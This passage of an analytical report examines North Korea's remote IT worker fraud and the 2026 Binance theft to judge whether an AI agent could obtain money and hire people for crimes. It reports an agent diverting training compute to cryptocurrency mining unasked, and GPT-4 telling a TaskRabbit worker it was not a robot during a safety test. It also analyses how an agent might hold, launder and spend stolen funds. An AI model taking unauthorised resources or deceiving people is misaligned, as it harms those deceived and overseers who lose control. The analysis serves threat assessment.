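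The scheme has spread geographically. *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025) reported that Google had seen more activity in Europe. In Recorded Future's data, about 80% of the companies were in North America, but the workers applied to companies in every region. In July 2026 an FBI official disclosed that one North Korean had done remote contract work inside an American federal agency, according to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*.

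The fraud has also spread to more industries. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) claims that it threatens nearly every industry that hires remote staff, including finance and healthcare. In Recorded Future's data, about 41% of the companies were in software and IT services, 26% in staffing and consulting, and 10% in healthcare and biotechnology. Of the companies that made offers to the Nisos team, 42.6% were technology companies.

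However, a job at a hospital company may still be a programming job. More than 70% of the positions the Nisos team pursued were in software or data. There is less evidence that workers have moved into other professions, and the best of it comes from Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*. By August 2026, this security company had helped identify five likely North Korean workers that year, in IT, sales and marketing, and medical roles. Three worked for one Australian healthcare organisation and posed as Chinese. The other two worked in financial services.

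Five cases can show that such jobs exist, but not how common they are. Huntress is also not certain about any of the five, because it inferred the workers' origin from their identity papers, working hours and equipment. In four of the cases, someone had become suspicious before Huntress investigated. Huntress found the fifth by searching its clients' systems for similar signs, 13 days after the person had started work. Other companies may employ such workers without suspecting it.

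### How much money it brings in

Published estimates of the scheme's revenue differ by a factor of three.

| Who made or reported the estimate | Revenue |
|---|---|
| UN experts, in an older estimate | $250–600 million a year |
| CSIS | $350–800 million a year, as of 2024 |
| U.S. Treasury | Nearly $800 million in 2024 |
| Flare and IBM | About $500 million a year |

The U.S. Treasury gives its figure in a press release about sanctions and doesn't explain how it got the number. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives $800 million as the top of a range. Anyone who quotes "$800 million" alone may therefore be presenting the highest plausible value as the most likely one.

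Multiplying the number of workers by what each earns is one way to test the estimates. The MSMT's headcount for early 2025 adds up to 1,450 to 3,200 workers. At $3,500 to $10,000 a month each, together they would earn about $61 million to $384 million a year. To reach $800 million, even 3,200 workers would need to average $250,000 a year each.

Neither source reconciles the two sets of figures, but several things could explain the gap. The MSMT may have missed many workers. The older UN estimate of up to 10,000 workers abroad would fit the Treasury's total if each earned $80,000 a year, or about $6,700 a month. Some workers also earn far more than the typical range. The Treasury's total may include extortion or theft as well as wages, or it may be too high. The United States belongs to the MSMT, so the figures don't come from governments with opposing motives.

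The state's share makes a smaller difference. If workers earn $800 million and the state takes 85–90%, it receives $680–720 million. Correct estimates of what workers earn and what the state receives could therefore differ by more than $100 million.

The figures from Flare and IBM are harder to accept together. *North Korea's industrial-scale IT worker scheme rakes in half a billion dollars* (2026) reports that they found over 100,000 operatives in 40 countries, who bring in about $500 million a year. That is only $5,000 each a year, less than the MSMT's typical worker earns in two months. The article also reports that individual workers can earn over $300,000 a year. If the revenue figure is roughly right, most of the 100,000 can't be full-time workers with Western jobs. The total might include trainees, support staff or helpers.

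Court cases give a lower but firmer number. The U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that lasted several years, used the identities of at least 80 Americans and took more than $5 million from over 100 companies, or roughly $50,000 a company. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that charges American prosecutors announced in October 2026 concern $3 million from 70 employers, or about $43,000 each. At $50,000 an employer, North Korean workers would need 16,000 placements in a single year to earn $800 million. Investigators surely miss many placements, but the public cases include far fewer than that.

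It is reasonable to conclude that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, since even the MSMT's headcount is consistent with that. We can't tell from the estimates how fast it has grown, because different people made them using different methods. A rise from $250 million to $800 million could reflect better counting, or a comparison of the bottom of one range with the top of another. Better evidence of growth comes from investigators, who describe the scheme spreading to more countries and industries and using more kinds of hired help.

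Many of these investigators also have a commercial reason to make the threat look large and widespread. Nisos ends its account of the team by promoting a service that screens job applicants, and says that any company hiring remote programmers is a target. Okta sells software that checks who is logging in, and Rubrik, Huntress, Recorded Future, Flare and IBM all sell security products or services. That incentive casts more doubt on their sweeping claims than on their case records. Nisos took its counts from the team's own logs, and Huntress reported only five workers, though a larger number would have advertised its services better. Governments have interests as well, and the Treasury published its estimate while announcing new sanctions.

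### Why strangers are useful to this scheme

The Nisos team found work even though more than 99.9% of its applications failed, because rejections did it almost no harm. If each application has an independent 1 in 2,200 chance of an offer, a worker who sends 7,586 has about a 97% chance of getting at least one. Companies rarely investigate applicants they reject or warn competitors about them, so an organiser can fail thousands of times and keep going, which is possible in few other crimes.

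That failure rate is also weak evidence of how reliable hired strangers are, because employers did the rejecting, and for much of the work the applicants were North Korea's own staff. Strangers mostly did the parts that the staff couldn't do from abroad or didn't have time for. The organiser can check nearly all of those parts from a distance, which is an unusual advantage.

| Hired task | Does it look like ordinary work? | How the organiser can tell whether it worked |
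|---|---|---|
| Keeping a laptop running | Yes | The worker can connect to it |
| Writing software | Yes | The software runs |
| Attending an interview under another name | No | The company makes an offer |
| Taking a drug test for someone else | No | The company accepts the result |
| Receiving pay and passing it on | Partly | The money arrives |

If a facilitator unplugs a laptop, the worker will notice within minutes. Only the last task gives a helper much to steal, and the organiser can limit the loss by using many accounts and replacing the ones that fail. A facilitator who receives a share of a salary every month also has a reason to keep going, unlike someone who has already received a single payment for setting a fire.

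The scheme is good evidence that an organiser with no legal identity or physical presence can find people to do small, checkable jobs and replace them when they leave. Rubrik quotes the head of Nisos, a security company, who says that "hundreds of Americans" are happy to help. Nisos also believes that hundreds of laptop farms operate across the country. These are impressions rather than counts, but the FBI also reports that recruitment is widening. An AI agent that needed only this kind of help could probably find it.

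We can learn much less from the same evidence about finding people to hurt someone or damage a building. Hosting a laptop for a foreign worker is illegal, and facilitators have gone to prison for it, but it doesn't physically hurt anyone, and a person who needs money can easily believe the job is harmless. The sabotage cases are better evidence of what happens when the work is plainly dangerous.

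A job that looks harmless can support a serious crime, depending on how the organiser uses the access it provides. While following the team, Nisos learned that a staffing firm had placed one of the workers at an American nuclear utility. Screenshots in the team's messages that appeared to show the controls of an industrial system came from a training program with no connection to real equipment, and the utility had already dismissed the worker. If a facilitator was hosting that worker's laptop, the work would have been the same as hosting one from an insurance broker, and the pay presumably would have been the same too.

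## How much of the growth in job fraud is due to AI

North Korea evidently didn't need AI to build a large fraud. In the Fortune article *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, Gerut (2025) notes that the UN's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the IT worker scheme goes back to 2018, well before ChatGPT came out. But several technology companies credit AI with much of the scheme's recent growth.

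### The fraud without AI

AI's contribution is the difference between the fraud that took place and the fraud that would have taken place without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this difference "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers have to estimate the uplift.

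We can't estimate how much of the growth in job fraud is due to AI by counting how many fraudulent workers use it. Even if every one of them used a chatbot daily, it could be doubling the number of jobs each can hold, or only saving each ten minutes on emails he would have written anyway. Daily use is also common among honest programmers.

The growth of the fraud doesn't measure AI's contribution, which depends on how much fraud there would have been without AI. For example, the number of deceived companies might rise from 100 to 300 while AI tools spread. If it would have reached 250 without them, AI added 50. But employers have also become more careful, so the number might instead have fallen to 60 without AI. In that case, AI added 240, which is more than the whole increase.

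### What the technology companies saw

AI helps with applications from the start. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (April 2025) describes the online services that suspected facilitators signed in to. Some write and criticise CVs, and others fill in application forms and track each candidate's progress. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes users who fitted CVs to particular jobs and invented people to give references. By June, according to a follow-up from OpenAI, some users who had previously produced CVs one at a time were trying to automate the process.

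To prepare for interviews, the facilitators used services that run practice sessions and suggest improvements. OpenAI saw apparent applicants ask ChatGPT how to answer interview questions, but didn't see them use its speech tools. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that some workers disguised their accents with voice-changing software. The companies are less sure how often workers change their faces on live video. Okta mentions recordings of suspected cases, while CrowdStrike (2025), a security company that has investigated many of these workers, says in one place that they "reportedly" do this and in another that they "very likely" do.

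In the data behind Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the workers used AI most after they got a job. About 80% of their activity on Claude was consistent with already being employed. Programming made up 90% of the activity, mostly on the parts of websites and apps that users see, and interview preparation made up the other 10%. The workers also asked for help with office life. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples, a worker asks what a colleague means by "we had our first picnic of the season". Workers who used OpenAI's models wanted excuses for avoiding video calls and for working odd hours, and Microsoft saw workers use AI to keep the tone of each false identity consistent.

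These percentages measure how much workers use Claude for each task, not how much its help matters. A worker who spends 10% of his time with Claude on interviews might not have been hired without that help.

Each company saw only part of the scheme. Okta couldn't see what facilitators did after logging in to each service, so it partly guessed based on what the service offers. OpenAI could read its users' requests but couldn't tell their locations or nationalities. In February it said it saw "only a small portion" of the activity, and in June it said it couldn't assess whether the operations succeeded.

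Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that the workers don't seem able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. But Anthropic saw only what they asked Claude. People mostly ask for help with things they find difficult, so judging programmers by their questions alone would underrate them. Anthropic's published examples are also simulated, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. In one meeting that Recorded Future saw, a manager praised a worker's programming, though that worker may also have had help from AI.

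Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to the scheme. It found that AI helps these workers "get hired, stay hired" and misuse their access, and that people still choose the aims and targets. By March 2026 it had not seen criminals or hostile states use AI agents on a large scale, mainly because the agents were too unreliable. None of these companies estimates how much smaller the job fraud would be without AI.

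### CrowdStrike's figures

The best-known growth figure comes from CrowdStrike, which found that North Korean workers infiltrated more than 320 companies between July 2024 and June 2025. That was 220% more than the year before, when the total must have been about 100.

CrowdStrike says the workers achieved this "by leveraging GenAI at every stage" of getting and keeping a job. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) goes further and says they used AI to "automate every phase". The full report describes more limited uses. Workers write CVs with AI, use it to help with programming, and probably disguise themselves with it. Gerut likewise attributes most of their success to automating and streamlining the work.

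The timing fits this explanation. *Jasper Sleet*, an earlier report named after Microsoft's label for these workers, says the company has seen them use AI since 2024. But CrowdStrike inferred that AI caused the increase because it observed a large increase and widespread use of AI. It doesn't compare workers who use AI with workers who don't, or the same workers before and after they started using it.

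The count comes from CrowdStrike's searches of its own customers' systems, so it could rise because the company gained customers. That can't explain the whole increase, because the number of all intrusions in which a person operated inside a customer's network rose by only 27% over the same period. If general growth in CrowdStrike's business raised the job fraud count by 27%, an increase of about 2.5-fold remains (3.2 ÷ 1.27). However, CrowdStrike may have become much better at spotting these particular workers. Adam Meyers, who runs its work on hostile groups, told Gerut that his team investigated about one case a day, which is close to the rate at which it counted infiltrated companies.

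CrowdStrike's 2026 figures don't continue the series. In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) says that incidents linked to North Korea rose by more than 130%, and that the activity of Famous Chollima, its name for the group behind the workers, more than doubled. In a June report on technology companies, CrowdStrike (2026) said the group carried out 47% of all state-sponsored hands-on operations against the sector. The August summary of the next hunting report (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes the group's attacks on cryptocurrency companies but gives no new count of deceived employers.

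The two growth figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts infiltrated companies and the second counts incidents, and Famous Chollima also does ordinary hacking. Even if they were comparable, a slowdown from 220% to somewhat over 100% while AI tools improved would be only weak evidence against AI as the main cause, since percentage growth tends to fall as totals rise. For example, doubling from 320 companies adds 320, which is more than the 220 added by growing from 100 to 320.

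### Other explanations for the growth

Remote work spread rapidly during the pandemic in 2020, giving North Korean programmers many more jobs to apply for. This probably helps explain why the scheme is so large, but it doesn't explain why CrowdStrike's count more than tripled in a single year, long after 2020.

Job fraud may also have grown because North Korea put more people to work on it. Anthropic argues that North Korea could once deploy only as many workers as it could train for years at its best universities, and that AI has removed this limit. If so, the workforce should have grown quickly, but the available headcounts don't show this. The MSMT's headcount for early 2025 is well below the older UN one, though the two used different methods. If North Korea did hire more people because AI let it use less skilled ones, the extra staff would be part of AI's contribution, so we can't simply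 divide the growth between AI and a larger workforce.

Better detection alone could produce a large increase in the number of cases found. Suppose 1,000 of CrowdStrike's customers employed such a worker in both years, and CrowdStrike found 10% of these cases in the first year and 32% in the second. Its count would rise from 100 to 320 even though the fraud hadn't grown. This is an extreme case, but governments and security companies have published many warnings about the scheme, each describing signs that employers can look for. Publicity also helps AI companies find more of the scheme's AI use. Anthropic used recent public reporting to find many of the accounts it banned.

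A few busy facilitators can also make a large difference. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept 90 laptops for the workers, helped them get 309 jobs that paid $17.1 million. That is almost as many jobs as the number of companies CrowdStrike later found in a year, although her total covers a longer period. Okta dates the exposure of an Arizona laptop farm, evidently hers, to May 2024, before CrowdStrike's 12 months began. If North Korea had recruited several more people like her, the fraud could have grown a great deal with no change in AI.

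Police action may even have raised the number of deceived companies. Meyers says American police have put "a big dent" in the laptop farms, and that the workers are turning to Europe, where new farms serve workers posing as employees in Romania and Poland. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, so someone who holds three jobs for four months each deceives three companies in a year but earns no more than if he had kept one job throughout. An increase in infiltrated companies can therefore mean that employers are catching workers sooner.

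The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Main cause of the growth | Companies discovered | Jobs each worker holds at once | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves each worker time | More | More | Higher |
| More workers | More | Same | Higher |
| More facilitators | More | More, if a shortage of facilitators had held workers back | Higher |
| Better detection | More | Same | Same or lower |
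| Shorter jobs | More | Same | Same or lower |

CrowdStrike measured only the number of companies where the fraud was discovered, which would rise under every explanation. Data on earnings would help distinguish between the explanations, but the published estimates are too inconsistent to show a trend.

### Why the teams still hire people

The best evidence against a dominant role for AI is that North Korean teams still pay people for work that AI might do. According to the FBI's October 2026 alert, they hire freelancers to send applications, attend interviews and do whole jobs. If an AI system could do all of this for a small fee, a team would have little reason to give a programmer in Pakistan part of the salary. The FBI also says the range of hired help is growing, even though AI tools have been improving for years.

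This is strong evidence that AI hasn't replaced the human labour in the scheme. It is weaker evidence about how much AI has helped, partly because AI can't do some of the hired work, such as taking drug tests. As employers become more suspicious and ask for more proof of identity, a team needs more people even if AI writes all its applications.

Applying and programming are better tests, because AI can do much of both. But a freelancer who takes over a job also deals with the employer, attends meetings and notices when something has gone wrong, which saves the North Korean from supervising an AI system. The people they hire may also be using AI. In June 2025 OpenAI saw a core group of users automating CVs and a second group, probably contractors, using ChatGPT to help with job applications.

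AI has partly replaced human workers in another kind of fraud. Anthropic describes a Chinese company whose dating apps had about three AI personas for every real person. The AI wrote most of the messages, and the company hired people mainly for things like live video calls. Nobody has shown a similar ratio in job fraud. Employers expect working software and sensible answers in meetings for months, which is presumably harder to fake than flirting on a dating app.

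### More jobs and more helpers per worker

AI could also have led North Korean workers to hire more people. A worker who passes his jobs to freelancers has to explain each task, relay the employer's questions and remember what he said under each false identity, usually in a foreign language. AI can translate and summarise all of this, so one worker may be able to manage more people.

In a hypothetical example, a worker can hold two jobs if he programs without AI, and three if he uses AI to program faster. If he instead hires freelancers to program and uses AI to manage the messages, he might hold six jobs and employ six people. An outsider who saw the six hires might conclude that AI contributed little, although the worker couldn't have run the arrangement without it.

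Some of the evidence fits this account. Okta found facilitators using AI services to handle messages for dozens of candidates, each with several identities. OpenAI's core users asked for help with tools to track applications and with text that resembled job adverts for contractors. According to Gerut, CrowdStrike found that chatbots help workers to hold several jobs simultaneously. But none of these companies says how many more jobs AI lets a worker hold. Anthropic writes that each operator "can likely" keep several jobs that would have been impossible without AI, but it inferred this from how the workers used Claude and didn't count their jobs.

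AI has probably made a real difference, mainly by improving the workers' English. Honest applicants can use AI to polish their letters too, but people who write poor English gain more from it than people who already write well. The evidence doesn't justify putting a number on AI's effect, and certainly doesn't justify attributing all of CrowdStrike's 220% figure to AI.

### Data that would settle it

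The most useful figure would be the number of jobs each worker held at the same time, before and after his team adopted AI. Nisos read logs showing that teams keep such records. But the Nisos count of false identities per worker covers only one team, after AI tools had become common, and an identity isn't always a job. Investigators who have seized computers from older teams may hold comparable records from before ChatGPT.

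Researchers would also need to know how long each job lasted and how many facilitators and freelancers the team paid to help with it. If the average worker went from two jobs to four while the number of helpers per worker stayed the same, AI would be a likely cause. If the number of helpers per worker also doubled, the extra helpers might explain the whole increase, or AI might have enabled the team to manage them. Comparing teams that adopted AI at different times would help to separate these possibilities, since a change in the job market or in police activity should affect all of them at about the same time.

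Another test could compare AI companies' records with employers' records. OpenAI and Anthropic know when they banned each account, and employers who later discovered a North Korean worker have his dated code and messages. If his work suddenly got worse after a ban, that would be good evidence that he depended on AI. If it didn't, he might have managed without AI or opened an account with another company the same day.

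## Stolen cryptocurrency and whether it can pay for crime

North Korea's IT workers together earn about $800 million a year, according to the highest published estimate. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole almost eight times as much in under four hours from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI holds North Korea responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), but North Korea denies it.

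An organiser that could steal on this scale would not necessarily have solved the problem of money, the second of the five conditions for a successful scheme. Stolen coins are hard to spend, and the thieves have to share them with the people who turn them into ordinary money.

### How much North Korea has stolen

Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a blockchain, which is a public ledger. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, so specialist companies try to work out who controls them. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, North Korea has stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, more than half of it in 2026. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) covers 2025, and the MSMT has its own count for 2024.

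| Year | Stolen by North Korea | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| 2025 | About $2 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, including Binance | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

Roughly three quarters of the 2025 total came from a single theft in February, when the hacking group TraderTraitor took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. That was the largest known cryptocurrency theft until the one at Binance.

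The jump in 2026 also comes from one theft, the $6.3 billion taken from Binance. Without it, the 2026 total would have been about $1.1 billion, well below the total for 2025. TRM Labs counted $643 million in the first half of the year, most of it from two attacks in April, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In the autumn another exchange, Bitget, said that North Korean hackers had stolen more than $387 million from it. Together with the Binance theft, these sums come to about $7.3 billion, close to TRM Labs' figure for the year.

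Theft is therefore a very uneven source of income. The IT workers bring in some money every month, whereas the hackers depend on one or two large thefts a year and can't know when the next will come. A state can manage this because it has other income, but an organiser who had to pay workers regularly and had no savings would find it harder.

The tracing companies disagree about the long-run total. Chainalysis attributes $13.24 billion of the $22.34 billion stolen worldwide since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, according to *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026). That is more than TRM Labs counts over a period four years longer, so the two companies probably attribute some thefts differently. Both sell tracing services and benefit from publicity about theft. Rivals can check the amounts against the public ledger, but outsiders mostly have to trust the companies to identify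 the thieves correctly.

Stolen cryptocurrency matters a great deal to North Korea. An older estimate by a UN panel of experts found that these thefts supplied about half of the country's foreign currency.

### Five months of preparation

*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises the account of the theft that Binance published on 3 November. In June, an employee on the team that develops the wallets where Binance stores its coins downloaded a program that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the employee's computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.

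In September the hackers found another engineer, who was looking for a new job. One hacker posed as a project director and offered the engineer interviews with a personnel officer and the chief executive of a company that didn't exist (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*). The hackers also shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, which helped win the engineer's trust. They then set a test assignment containing hidden code, which infected the engineer's computer.

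On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they used one of these to start the theft. They emptied the first few wallets in four minutes and were still moving coins nearly four hours later, while Binance was trying to lock them out.

This account comes from the victim, which has reason to make the attack sound exceptionally clever. It may also be incomplete. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that Binance first blamed one engineer's laptop and later found further breaches. According to its chief executive, the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

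North Koreans pose as job applicants in the IT worker scheme, but in the Binance case they posed as employers, and the engineer who did the assignment unknowingly helped with the theft. Unwitting help avoids most of the problems sceptics raise about hired criminals. The hackers didn't have to find someone willing to break the law, and the engineer didn't have to be loyal or follow a plan.

The engineer may also have had a reason to keep quiet. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that employees who suspect a fake interviewer can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. He doesn't know whether this happened at Binance.

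The hackers could also fail often and still make money. Binance says it prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a separate attempt to rob it, which is uncertain, the hackers succeeded once in 58 attempts. That one success would still have brought in an average of about $109 million per attempt. The hackers seem to lose as little from a failed break-in as the IT workers lose from a failed job application.

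### The victim's AI

Segal argues that the only new part of the attack was its use of Binance's own AI tool. The fake recruiter, the infected file and the reused passwords were all familiar methods, and in his words "none of it required a model". His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he gains from worry about fake interviews, but he still calls that part of the attack old.

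Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as blaming AI for the theft, although the sentence is about hacking in general. Zhao also has an interest in saying this, because an exchange looks less careless if AI has made everyone easier to rob. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such thefts soon. That prediction could be right even if Segal is right about the October theft.

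Segal gives good reasons to think the hackers didn't need AI of their own, but they may have used it anyway. Landymore wonders whether they made the photos and videos with AI, and nobody outside the group knows. The attackers may have destroyed some of the evidence when they destroyed their traces.

The hijacked tool is an example of a different danger. Companies give AI tools access to their computers to do useful work, and a thief who takes control of such a tool may get the same access. The AI in this case was a tool that the thieves found after breaking in. It had no harmful goal and hired nobody.

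### Why stolen coins are hard to spend

Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to spend than stolen cash. Anyone can track the coins, and most shops, landlords and employees want ordinary money. Exchanges can convert the coins, but they can also refuse or freeze them if they recognise where the coins came from.

Some cryptocurrencies also have an issuer that can disable individual coins, even when a thief controls them. Tether and Circle, which issue digital dollars, froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Greig reports that several other platforms said they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone's transactions.

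In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen and promised to cover all losses itself. It later reported about $2.85 billion. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, gives $2.7 billion and reports that a court has allowed the U.S. Justice Department to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it.

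Investigators could still see much of the rest as of 22 November. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that $2.35 billion was in wallets linked to the attack.

| Where the $6.3 billion was | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $2.85 billion | 45% |
| In wallets linked to the attack | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Elsewhere | About $1.1 billion | 17% |

More than three weeks after the theft, investigators were still watching more than four-fifths of the money, but that didn't mean they could recover it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, wrote on LinkedIn that about half of the money seemed to have moved so many times that recovering more would be "incredibly difficult". Frozen money may not have been recovered either, and Binance hasn't confirmed how much it has got back.

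The Bybit thieves kept far more. Two months after that theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said investigators had frozen only about 4% of the coins and lost track of about 28%. Almost everything stolen from Bybit was ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it. The share frozen thus depends heavily on what the thieves take, so the 45% at Binance is a poor guide to the next theft.

Even a freeze on that scale left the thieves and their partners with about $3.45 billion, more than twice the amount stolen from Bybit. A state that loses half of such a sum still has a lot of money. The FBI, the Secret Service and the biggest companies in the industry treated the $6.3 billion as an urgent priority, but they probably wouldn't do the same for a small organiser's $50,000.

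### The brokers

North Korea can't simply open an account and sell the coins, so it relies on other criminals. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds almost immediately to Chinese money launderers, in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes the coins. Other North Korean groups hand over their money more slowly, he said.

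If he is right, the published totals measure what the victims lost, not what North Korea received. In a hypothetical case, a broker is offered coins worth $100 million, expects to lose 45% of them to freezes, and wants $10 million for his costs and profit. He would pay at most $45 million. Nobody has published reliable figures for what TraderTraitor's brokers pay, so we can't say how much of the $6.3 billion will reach Pyongyang.

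Investigators disagree about who was moving the Binance coins. Barnhart thinks the activity that people attribute to North Korea is the work of its launderers. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, attributes the automated transfers to TraderTraitor itself and thinks it planned them in advance. The ledger doesn't show who controls an address, so it can't be used to settle the question. The disagreement matters for the comparison with AI because hackers who do most of the laundering with their own software need human partners only at the end, while hackers who sell the coins within hours need them from the start.

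Software clearly did much of the work of moving the stolen cryptocurrency. The tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions in the first few days. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought the process was probably automated with human oversight, and that it wasn't run by an AI agent. Ordinary programs have been able to repeat a fixed procedure quickly for decades.

North Korea has a great advantage in dealing with the brokers who launder its stolen cryptocurrency, because it will return with more. A broker who cheats it over one theft loses the chance to handle the next, which may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sellers on the drug markets sent out their parcels for the same reason. An AI agent with a single haul of stolen coins couldn't offer a broker any future business. It also couldn't go to the police, or send anyone to complain in person, if the broker kept everything.

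Guarantee marketplaces can partly make up for a newcomer's lack of long relationships. These are online markets where money launderers and other criminals advertise, and the operator holds deposits and payments in escrow, as some crime forums do. Chainalysis describes a growing trade in laundering as a service, in which specialised networks work for many criminals.

The best-known guarantee marketplace belonged to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, and closed in May 2025 after the messaging service Telegram shut down its channels. The U.S. Treasury found that the whole group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. That is less than 1% of the total and about 3% of what North Korea stole in 2024 alone. Both Treasury figures are minimums, so the real share could be higher. Still, they suggest that North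 Korea sold most of its coins through other brokers, and that these marketplaces matter more to criminals who lack its connections.

An AI agent might be one of those criminals. It would then have to trust the marketplace's operator, who could steal the deposits, as the drug market's administrators did in 2015.

### Could an AI agent do the same?

The evidence is quite different for each of three claims that people who worry about AI with money often conflate: that AI can help steal cryptocurrency, that it can hold the money, and that it can use the money to hire people.

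AI can very probably help steal cryptocurrency. The Chinese state group that misused Claude in 2025 had it do most of the work of breaking into organisations, and many of those skills would be useful for attacking an exchange. But the largest cryptocurrency theft on record took months of deceiving particular people, and as far as anyone has shown, humans planned it. The theft is good evidence that an organiser with no physical presence can get enormous sums, but it gives little reason to think an AI agent could do so without a skilled team.

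Holding cryptocurrency is much easier than stealing it. A bank asks for a customer's passport, but anyone who knows the secret key to a wallet controls its coins, and software can store a key as well as a person can. Bill Marino and Ari Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that this makes cryptocurrency unusually dangerous when AI agents can use it. An agent could own money without a bank's permission and pay people without giving a name, and its victims would usually be unable to reverse a payment.

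Marino and Juels are also concerned about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money automatically when some condition holds. Such a contract could act as escrow, so an agent and a helper who distrust each other wouldn't need to trust a human middleman as well. This would be a real help with crimes whose results a program can check, but much less help with physical jobs. A smart contract can't detect whether a warehouse has burned down, so the two sides would still have to agree on someone they trust to report the fire.

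The response to the Binance theft also weakens the idea that nobody can stop an agent's payments. Two companies froze more than a third of the stolen money in an hour without knowing who held the keys. An agent's keys are also only as safe as the computer that stores them, and whoever runs that computer can usually copy the keys or switch the machine off.

At least one AI agent has reportedly tried to acquire cryptocurrency without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes training an agent to carry out tasks by trial and error. Security alarms led the team to discover that the agent had diverted some of the computing power meant for its training to mining, or doing calculations that a cryptocurrency's network rewards with new coins. None of its instructions had mentioned mining, and the team regarded this as a side effect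 of the training.

This case is striking because the AI was the organiser and no human wanted the result. The agent may have stumbled on mining while trying out its tools, rather than because it wanted to be rich, and the published account contains no sign that it had any plan for the coins. It also set off the alarms. The incident is decent evidence that an agent may take resources nobody gave it, but very limited evidence about whether one could build up a fortune and keep it.

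The claim that an agent could turn money into hired help has the least evidence behind it. For small jobs, money is hardly an obstacle. The American who took a drug test for the Nisos team, for example, got only $300. If an agent had $100,000 in stolen coins and lost half to a broker, it could still make more than 160 payments of that size. It would have more difficulty finding the right people, checking their work and staying hidden.

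Paying helpers with stolen cryptocurrency could make it harder for an AI to stay hidden. The FBI published a list of addresses linked to the Binance theft and asked the industry to block them. A helper paid from one of these addresses may be unable to spend the money, and the ledger will keep a permanent record of the payment. If he thought he was running an errand, he might then learn from an exchange or the police that he had been working for a thief, which would give him good reason to cooperate with investigators.

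North Korea provides little evidence about paying strangers with stolen money, because it seems to spend the money on other things. Kaiser says the money goes to the weapons programme. Facilitators in the IT worker scheme typically take a share of the wages they help to earn, and launderers take a share of the coins they handle, so the organiser needs little money in advance.

That arrangement works only for crimes that make a profit. Setting fire to a building brings in no money to share, so whoever orders the fire has to pay from money they already have. An AI agent could start committing fraud with almost no money, but to hire someone to hurt people it would need savings or a user willing to pay.

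## Whether AI systems already hire people by themselves

In every well-documented case of an AI system hiring someone, people supplied the money. The first famous case was a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, check whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. During the test, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website where people find help with odd jobs.

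### The TaskRabbit test

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it wasn't, and the worker sent the solution. The account is so brief that it sounds as if GPT-4 had the idea of hiring a human and then tricked him.

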